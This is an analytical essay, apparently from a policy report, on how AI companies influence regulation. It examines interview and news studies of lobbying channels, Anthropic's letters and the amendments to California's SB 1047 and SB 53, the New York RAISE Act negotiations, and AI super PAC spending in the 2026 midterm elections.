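Since filings leave out so much, researchers have interviewed people who follow the policy process. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer. The rest were academics, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed the experts a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. The table gives the six channels they named most often and three that few raised.

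| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Presenting safety and innovation as a choice |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was made |
| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
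| Donations and gifts | 4 | Promising money to like-minded candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of standards bodies |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency more than it can read |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider before anyone drafts a rule. Several experts mentioned companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which can become the starting point for regulation. The state laws that require developers to write and publish their own safety plans seem to fit this pattern. But legislators may have copied the practice because they thought it was good.

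A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, and compared these arguments to debating the military using the military's own statistics. Others described pressures that have little to do with evidence. One said elected officials feel obliged to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. The same expert thought the appearance of an industry consensus was the biggest channel of influence, since governments often defer to it. Trade associations can create that appearance even when their members disagree.

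Most of the experts worried that industry would cause rules to be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the danger that Stigler emphasized. Most did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

These counts measure how many experts held each view, so a channel that 15 named may have changed fewer rules than one that four named. The list they were shown may have prompted some answers. Excluding company employees avoided self-serving accounts, but those employees know what their companies asked for. The interviews took place before California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier laws, so they can't explain any particular change to those texts.

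### What news coverage can establish

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in news reports. They defined 27 patterns that they consider mechanisms of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. Two people coded each of 100 articles independently and settled their disagreements together. They found 249 cases of these patterns. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments used to justify such behavior, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

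The articles came from two collections. The researchers drew 25 at random from 100 articles that members of their group had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports that they found by searching the periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the group's collection (about ten of 25) but only 3 percent of the Reuters reports (two of 75), so an estimate of how common lobbying is depends heavily on which collection is used.

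The difference is unsurprising, because the group had set out to collect articles about capture and used them mainly to check its categories. The Reuters sample is better for counting, but it is also skewed, because the researchers kept only articles whose headlines contained certain words, such as "antitrust", "summit" or "Musk". Politicians and executives also give many speeches around summits, which probably raises the count of public arguments relative to unpublicized work on drafts. Neither collection can include private meetings that no journalist heard about.

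The categories are also hard to apply. Before discussing their answers, the two coders chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One pattern is "government adopting industry framing", but an official who repeats a company's argument may already have believed it. Many other cases involve alleged breaches of copyright, privacy, labor or antitrust law, which have little to do with how legislators write frontier safety rules.

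Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. News coverage of this kind can show that companies have used a tactic and give researchers cases to investigate, but it is weak evidence of how often companies use it or whether it works.

### Moving between companies and government

The same study found ten cases of the revolving door, in which people move between public office and the companies affected by their decisions. Six were in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, officials owned a stake in a company while in office.

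A company that hires a former official gains someone who knows how decisions are made and whom to call. Wei and colleagues cite a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. This suggests that the hire improved Microsoft's access, though Microsoft was also an obvious company to invite because it was a large developer.

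Two of the experts independently raised the case of Cédric O, a former French minister with a reputation for criticizing the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the AI Act. This fits Allison's view that people's positions follow from their jobs.

The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024. Some saw no major problem yet, while others expected one once rules existed, because companies would compete to hire the people who had written them. An official hoping for such a job might go easier on a potential employer, and this leniency would leave even less evidence than a lobbying meeting.

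Companies also help pay the salaries of technical specialists in some congressional offices. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that extra expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. This could reflect industry influence, but an independent engineer would also advise against a duty that nobody can carry out. Comparing these offices' bills with those from offices whose specialists have other funding would help separate the two explanations.

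### Who supplies evidence in public

One theory of industry influence is that well-funded participants gain control over a decision by overwhelming regulators with technical material. The law professor Wendy Wagner calls this "information capture." If it were happening in public comments on AI, business submissions should contain more evidence than anyone else's.

Tran and colleagues found that they contain less. The researchers collected comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. After removing duplicates and submissions shorter than two pages, they had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its output against comments they had labeled by hand, and compared different kinds of commenters while holding comment length constant.

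A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, a trade association would cite about seven, a government body or civil society group about nine, and a university nearly ten. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites.

Trade associations complicate the comparison because many of them represent the same companies. They cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did, which suggests that firms leave some of the formal argument to them. But even the associations did not cite significantly more than universities or civil society groups.

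Businesses also did not stand out for citing their own work. Of the 38 organizations that produced 55 percent of self-citations, ten were businesses and thirteen were civil society groups. A few organizations, not only businesses, may be filling the public record with their own material.

These results make it hard to argue that companies win by flooding agencies with documented evidence, but companies could still win by withholding information. Nine of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named information management, which usually meant withholding facts about models and how companies build them, while only one named information overload. A company that withholds what it knows would submit the kind of thinly sourced comment that Tran and colleagues found.

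Citations are also a poor measure of private knowledge. A developer that reports an internal test or estimates its own compliance costs may have no publication to cite, yet an agency could give that claim more weight than ten academic papers. Tran and colleagues did not measure the effect of the comments, partly because many of the proposals never led to a rule.

Public comments may leave out the most important conversations, because they contain only what a company is willing to let rivals, journalists and judges read. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One interviewee thought that the stage before a draft exists might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. A company that gets its way at that stage has little need to send a detailed comment later, so a thin comment does not necessarily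 mean that the company lacked influence.

### What officials can check for themselves

Companies gain less from withholding information if officials can run their own tests. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators technical advice. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main civilian body that tests frontier models for the US government. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. The British government started its own program with £100 million.

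OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent a total of about $37 million on federal lobbying since the beginning of 2024, or more than $13 million a year, by POGO's count. Lobbying and testing are different, but the comparison gives a sense of how small the testing budget was. That budget can't be compared directly with the companies' own spending on testing, because developers don't generally publish those figures.

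Developers have more information about their models than the government does, as well as more money. A developer has the model's parameters, its training records, versions without safeguards and the engineers who built it. Government testers mostly work with what the developer agrees to share, for no more than 30 days under the June 2026 order. But security agencies hold classified information about hostile governments and hackers that developers lack.

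A shortage of expertise makes officials depend on others, but it doesn't always make rules weaker. Officials who can't verify a company's reassurances may wrongly believe them, or they may restrict a safe model. Better testing would reduce both errors, and Wei and colleagues suggest fully funding NIST as one way to make government rely less on industry.

In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 organizations that urged Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law. The two companies had their own reasons to favor the institute, since it tested models by agreement and had no power to block a release. But a stronger institute would also have helped officials find out when a developer's claims were wrong.

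## How company objections changed state bills

California's SB 1047 is the frontier AI bill in which company objections are easiest to trace, because its drafts, several company letters and the governor's reasons for vetoing it are all public. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. According to DLA Piper's *California's SB-1047* (2024), the bill would have required developers to assess the safety of advanced models before training them, report incidents, and answer to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division.

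### What SB 1047 first required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on April 8, required developers to decide before training whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model would have a hazardous capability. Such capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could exclude this had to certify it under penalty of perjury before the model existed. A developer that made an honest mistake had 30 days after training to report it and had to stop operating the model until it complied with the stricter rules.

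A developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model, but it needed strong cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm and describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer also had to hold back any model that still posed an unreasonable risk.

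The attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, and 30 percent for later violations. A court could also order the company to delete the model, but unlike the fines, this required harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Frontier Model Division would write safety standards, accredit outside certifiers and charge developers fees to cover its costs.

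### Anthropic's letter and the August amendments

Anthropic (2024) wrote on July 23 to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which would consider the bill next. The company did not support the current text but promised to do so if legislators made all the changes it listed. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning lawsuits against a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It said its own leaders had spent months on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and applying the policy to a product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. It warned that a state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily demand the wrong things.

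Anthropic proposed relying on deterrence. Each company would publish a safety plan of its own design, and before any harm occurred, the state would mainly check that the company followed the plan and told the truth about it. If a flaw in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic thought developers should have a duty to try to prevent misuse because they can train a model to refuse to help, whereas a laptop maker should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop.

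Wiener amended the bill on August 15. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes from the perspective of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group that helped bring the bill forward. The table compares the April draft, Anthropic's requests and the amended bill.

| Provision | April 2024 draft | Anthropic's request | After August 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | No new agency | Division dropped; an existing agency takes three of its tasks, under a nine-member board |
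| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" | Quality of the safety plan counts in judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the plan |
| Fines before harm | Allowed | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or imminent catastrophic risk | Only for imminent risk |
| Criminal exposure | Certification under penalty of perjury | No mention of perjury | Statement of compliance, with no new criminal liability |
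| Deleting a model | Courts could order it | Keep a few highly secure copies | No explicit mention |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Required | Delete | Kept |
| Uniform public prices | Required | Delete | Deleted |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | No request | Compulsory, with binding rules for auditors |

Legislators fully made two of the first six changes on Anthropic's detailed list. They deleted the pricing rule and made the quality of a company's plan relevant to its liability. They partly made the changes Anthropic wanted on the regulator and on enforcement before harm occurs. They eased the whistleblower rules only for contractors, and they kept the identity checks, which Anthropic wanted dropped. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the bill was now halfway between Anthropic's version and the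 original. It said it believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain.

The evidence that Anthropic influenced the text is unusually direct. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* quotes Wiener, the bill's author, as saying that "we've addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". He had some reason to exaggerate his concessions, since he still needed votes and a signature, but one amendment is hard to explain as a coincidence. Anthropic suggested that a person who fine-tunes someone else's model should become responsible for it only after spending $10 million, or 10 percent of the original cost if that was higher, and the amended bill set the threshold at $10 million.

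Other changes had more than one source. The April draft required the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions for lawsuits by injured people, asking jurors to compare a developer's safety protocol with those of similar companies. So the idea that a better protocol should reduce liability was in the bill three months before Anthropic's letter. Calvin credits startups as well as larger companies with the removal of the pricing rule.

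Safety advocates also won some changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already proposed making outside audits compulsory. The August amendments then let the state's Government Operations Agency write binding rules for auditors, whereas the old division could only have offered guidance. Anthropic listed this power among its remaining concerns. Another amendment narrowed an exemption for harm done with publicly accessible information, so that it no longer covered a weapon recipe pieced together from obscure virology papers.

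The August text was weaker on fines than Anthropic had asked for. The company had accepted penalties for developers that ignored their own plans or lied about them, even if nobody was hurt. According to Calvin, the amended bill allowed fines only when a violation caused harm or an imminent risk, although the attorney general could still ask a court to order a company to comply. Anthropic's letter therefore can't fully explain the change.

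Whether the public lost from this depends on how well deterrence works. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has good reason to prevent it. But a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth, and bankruptcy would limit what the company pays, so the threat of liability is weakest for the worst outcomes. Enforcement before harm avoids this problem, but it requires a regulator that knows which precautions to demand, and Anthropic thought in 2024 that no regulator did.

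### The veto and its stated reasons

The concessions did not win over most of the industry. On the day of Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. The trade association NetChoice and its co-signers acknowledged the amendments in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) but said the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse". The legislature passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Overriding the veto would have required two-thirds of each chamber, which meant 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received there.

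Newsom (2024) made three main criticisms of the bill in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. A threshold based on computing and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, giving the public a false sense of security. The bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. It also was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

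This list omits OpenAI's central argument, that frontier models raised questions of national security and competition with China that only the federal government should handle. Newsom disagreed, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. OpenAI did mention some provisions, including the state board, but mainly to say that federal agencies should do the work.

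OpenAI also warned that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Newsom opened his message by noting that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so he may well have worried about losing them, though he could have had this worry without any lobbying. But moving away would not have exempted a company unless it also gave up its Californian customers, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state.

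Meta's objections were closer to the governor's. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a policy executive at the company, criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". This resembles Newsom's complaint about evidence. Sherman also objected to the burden on developers of open-source models, which others can download and modify, but Newsom didn't mention open source in his message.

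Investors wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the models themselves. In Andreessen Horowitz's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, Midha said the bill's focus on models was a basic flaw that adding a $100 million cost threshold did not fix. Newsom's interest in where a system is used partly matches this view. But his worry about small models suggests covering more developers, which startup investors were not asking for.

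An earlier concession had widened this gap. The April draft covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if it took less computing to train. A later amendment limited the bill to models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million. This change spared smaller developers and also removed some cheap but capable models from the bill. Neither version would have covered the small, specialized models that Newsom mentioned.

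The closest match is with an August 7 letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House Science Committee (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that the bill relied on tests and standards that had yet to be developed. She supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and the same seven words appear in Newsom's message. Perhaps one of his staff was working from her letter, or perhaps both offices were using a phrase already in circulation. Newsom used it to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute rather than to criticize the bill, so it is better evidence that he had heard her arguments than that they persuaded him.

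Seven other House Democrats from California joined Lofgren in asking Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their objection that developers can't reasonably be expected to control everything users do with a model. Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over Restrictive* (2024), but repeated that the federal government should handle the issue, an argument Newsom had not accepted.

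These politicians and the companies did not act independently. OpenAI cited the congressional letters as support, and Lofgren cited Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe as a sign of what might happen in California. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely, a strong critic of Andreessen Horowitz, claims that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticize the bill. If he is right, some of the congressional opposition resulted from lobbying. But Lofgren had worked on AI law for years and supported parts of SB 1047, including its protection for whistleblowers, so she did not simply want the industry left alone.

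### SB 53 as a test of the veto

Newsom signed Wiener's new bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His signature suggests that the earlier bill's selection of models by size was not his main reason for the veto, because SB 53 kept the compute threshold, added the revenue test, and again ignored how a model was used.

Newsom's complaint about evidence fits the sequence of events better. After the veto, he asked a group of experts to recommend an approach to frontier AI, and their work guided the drafting of SB 53. By choosing the experts, he could influence the result. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Even so, the group supported independent evaluation of AI systems, but the version of SB 53 that Newsom signed does not require it.

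SB 53 dropped the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the restriction on releasing dangerous models. Pillsbury (2024) reports that the version of SB 1047 sent to Newsom allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, a cap of at least $10 million for any covered model. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers, both of which Lofgren had praised. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), a state department will recommend updates to the law every year, which suits Newsom's demand for adaptable rules.

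SB 53 closely resembles Anthropic's proposal of July 2024. Companies write their own safety plans, the state checks whether they follow them, no new regulator oversees the industry, and most incident reports are due within 15 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, although it left out the shared liability for catastrophes that the company had called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that if the law required only transparency, developers could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

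Lawmakers removed the clause requiring independent audits starting in 2030 only days before Anthropic endorsed the bill. Anthropic's 2024 letters don't support the conclusion that the cut was a condition of its support. The company had objected to binding state rules for auditors but not to audits themselves, and it named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation flexible. Another company, a trade association or the governor's office could equally have asked for the cut. Settling the question would require a record of who requested it.

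California took up AI audits again in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither law requires frontier developers to undergo them. The office of Senator McNerney, SB 813's author, describes a "voluntary flexible framework" under which independent verification organizations assess AI systems. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, so it regulates the auditors rather than the companies they examine.

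OpenAI and Anthropic backed these bills. Safety groups also supported SB 813, while several technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A large developer with its own safety staff may welcome a certificate that competitors would struggle to earn, as Stigler's theory would predict. Trade associations also represent those competitors, and they may fear that customers and courts will come to expect a certificate even though the law does not require one.

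### How a signature deadline changed New York's bill

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. An industry-funded super PAC later spent heavily on the congressional race of one of its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores. The table compares the bill as passed in June with the version that Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers agreed to in December, and with California's law.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 | California's SB 53 |
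|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Outside audit | Annual | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
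| Test of company size | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million in revenue for most duties | $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| State office for frontier AI | None | New office in the financial regulator | None |

Hochul could bargain over the text because of how bills reach her. The legislature sends them to her in batches during the rest of the year, and each delivery starts a short period in which she must sign or veto. Before it ends, she can offer to sign if lawmakers promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. The sponsors must then choose between accepting a weaker law and risking a veto.

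A hypothetical example shows how much power this gives the governor. Suppose that strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 10 (the bill as passed), and that her ideal is 4. She prefers any law between 0 and 8 to having none, because all of them are closer to 4 than 0 is, but she would veto the bill at 10. If lawmakers make the last offer before the deadline, they can get almost 8. If she makes it, they have to accept 4 or start again. Suppose a company then persuades her that 3 would be better than 4. The strictest law she will sign drops from 8 to 6, twice the change in her ideal. Lawmakers can avoid this only if they can override a veto or correctly guess that she is bluffing.

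The months between passage and signature also make lobbying simpler. In June a company had to worry about 213 legislators, but by the autumn it needed to persuade only the governor and her staff. Safety groups could lobby her too, and New York still ended up stricter than California on reporting deadlines and the new office.

Companies had a sensible reason to want New York to match California, because they would otherwise have to follow two sets of definitions. Matching California also gave Hochul a reason for the changes other than pleasing companies. But it explains the changes to the definitions better than the cut in fines. New York needed California's definitions to spare companies duplicate paperwork, but it could have used them and kept its much larger fines, since a larger fine doesn't add compliance work.

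California's governor has less room than New York's to bargain after a bill passes. Newsom had until September 30, 2024, to sign or veto SB 1047, and the legislature had finished its session, so he could not send the text back for changes. Anyone who wanted different wording had to get it before the final vote or wait for another bill. California needed a veto and a second bill to reach much the same compromise that New York reached within one bill. In both states, the legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but the governor kept it from becoming law.

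### Bills that went against industry

California and New York dropped their audit requirements, but Illinois legislators passed one and the governor left it in. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. This suggests that companies did not decide what went into these laws. If they had, Illinois should have copied the California and New York versions without audits.

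The audit requirement is a limited loss for the companies. Because the audit covers only compliance and each developer writes its own safety plan, a developer that keeps its promises has little to fear, even if those promises are modest. Companies also have time to ask Congress to override the state law before the first audits begin. Still, an auditor can catch a company that publishes an impressive plan and ignores it, which was one of the problems Anthropic wanted the law to address in 2024.

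Connecticut's governor signed SB 5 even though a trade association had asked him to veto it. NetChoice and its allies had made the same kind of request about SB 1047 in California, where the governor did veto the bill. Their letter may not have caused that veto, since a similar appeal failed in Connecticut. Asking for a veto takes almost no effort, so an association has reason to try even when it expects to lose, and a veto that follows such a letter is weak evidence that the letter caused it.

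## Campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Election spending can change AI rules by helping to decide who sits in the legislature or by frightening current legislators. Donors have to win races to change who holds office, but they may be able to influence current legislators without spending the money if those legislators expect an attack.

Most of this money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. AI companies followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favor rules the donors oppose, and supporting allies and potential allies in both parties.

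### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future is the largest network of AI super PACs. It launched in August 2025 and had raised about $125.8 million by October 29, 2026, according to Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election*. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Those five donors account for all but about $800,000 of the total. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Stan (2026) explains in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the network wants Congress to pass light national rules that override state laws.

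Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Scripps News (2026) reports in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that Anthropic itself supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised. Sledge reports that the company gave its money to a nonprofit associated with the network and ruled out using it on elections. But a restricted gift can still help a campaign if it pays for work that other donors would otherwise have to fund.

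Both networks promote AI and rely largely on technology money, but they disagree about how strict federal law should be. They also disagree about whether states should keep the right to set their own safeguards, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### Why the spending totals differ

The business news outlet NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms and Public First spent more than $63 million, though the second figure comes from Public First itself. Together, the two groups would have spent more than $117 million. But Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gives a total of only $79 million for all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats.

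Part of the gap comes from spending outside congressional races. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and its nonprofit affiliate Build American AI spent more than $5 million on advertisements that endorsed no candidate. Public First's own figure of $63 million probably explains more of the gap. Sledge found in election filings that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. UA.News puts Leading the Future's share at $27.4 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First, and neither network spent heavily on candidates after the primaries. Public First's total may therefore include issue advertising and transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million it gave to one supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53.

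The total for Leading the Future may also be too low. The group raised $125.8 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it paid out roughly $105 million, almost twice what NDTV Profit counted. Staff, consultants and issue advertising could account for much of it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

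Other technology donors spent much more. The Straits Times' *US midterms* puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million and the crypto industry's at $166 million. Musk owns an AI company, but he spent $205 million on one Senate race in Texas, supporting the Republican Ken Paxton, who lost. His defeats and the crypto industry's are not evidence about the AI networks.

### What the win rates hide

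Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 (85 percent) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit counted. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races (59 percent). These rates mostly reflect which races each network chose. A group that backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance would expect 42 winners even if its money had no effect.

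Leading the Future's choices closely resembled this invented case. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and many of its candidates had little record on AI. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which lets a group reward loyalty and improve its win rate for relatively little money.

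In *Election results*, White also looks at competitive races alone, defined as those that forecasters rate as toss-ups or leaning to one party. The side with crypto and AI money lost nine of the first twelve that news organizations called, and $74.7 million went to losing campaigns. But crypto groups spent $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate race. The table leaves out crypto and shows what the two AI networks did. It adds Montana, which was called later, and Florida's 25th District, which Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe as hotly contested.

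| Race | Network | Spending | Side taken | Did that side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked super PAC | $4.1–4.8 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | No |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | For Aaron Flint (Republican) | No |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | No |
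| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | Over $300,000, in the primary | For Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Yes |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Yes |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | For Rhett Marques (Republican) | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Yes |

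Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of four races, and Public First did in two of three. UA.News notes that Public First also backed several other Republicans who lost, so its record in close races may be worse. With so few races, the difference between the two networks' records means very little.

Party explains the results better than AI policy does. Five of the six Republicans in the table lost, whichever network supported or opposed them. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republicans in close Senate races in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

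### The national swing and the exit polls

Democrats took both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times reported that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its top five races. A few million dollars of AI money could hardly have offset a swing that large, so its failure in 2026 doesn't show that it would fail in an ordinary year.

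AI may have contributed to the swing. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That question combined AI with data centers, which were the more visible issue. By Stan's count, voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. People can object to a data center because of its effect on their electricity bills without having an opinion on safety audits.

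South Carolina shows the same difficulty. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet Graham, his pick for the race, lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The AI industry's support may have hurt Graham by confirming the nickname, but Republicans also lost Senate races where AI groups spent little or nothing, including those in Iowa and Texas.

The swing is a weaker explanation for Jimmy Gomez's defeat. Gomez, a sitting Democrat in California, lost his House seat to Angela Gonzalez-Torres in a very good year for his party. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules than the industry does, had spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for her. AI money may have helped decide the race, though an incumbent can lose for many local reasons.

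Campaign money is more likely to affect who wins in primaries, where party labels don't help voters decide and many candidates are little known. According to UA.News, Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for this reason and because it hoped to shape candidates' approach to AI early. Public First's spending may have mattered most in the primary of Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. The group spent more than $1.6 million on the race, which she won narrowly according to NDTV Profit but easily according to Miller and colleagues. If the win was narrow, the money could have decided who co-chaired the commission.

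### The Bores primary as a test of deterrence

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for a House seat in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him before the Democratic primary in June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is two-fifths of everything the two groups spent on primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

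Bores's defeat is weak evidence that the attack worked. Public First outspent its rival by almost two to one, so Bores should have won if money had decided the race. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported at the outset that Bores was far from the frontrunner and that becoming the industry's first enemy had helped his campaign. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the attack did not replace a supporter of AI rules with an opponent.

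The race's deterrent effect depends more on what other legislators concluded from it. Suppose a legislator thinks sponsoring an AI bill brings a one-in-four risk of an attack that would lose them four points of the vote. The expected loss is one point. If voters don't care about the bill, dropping it is safer, but if sponsoring it gains two points, the threat won't deter the legislator. Fairshake benefited from the fact that few Americans own cryptocurrency or think much about it. By 2026, voters already had strong feelings about AI, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear those voters more than the industry's spending.

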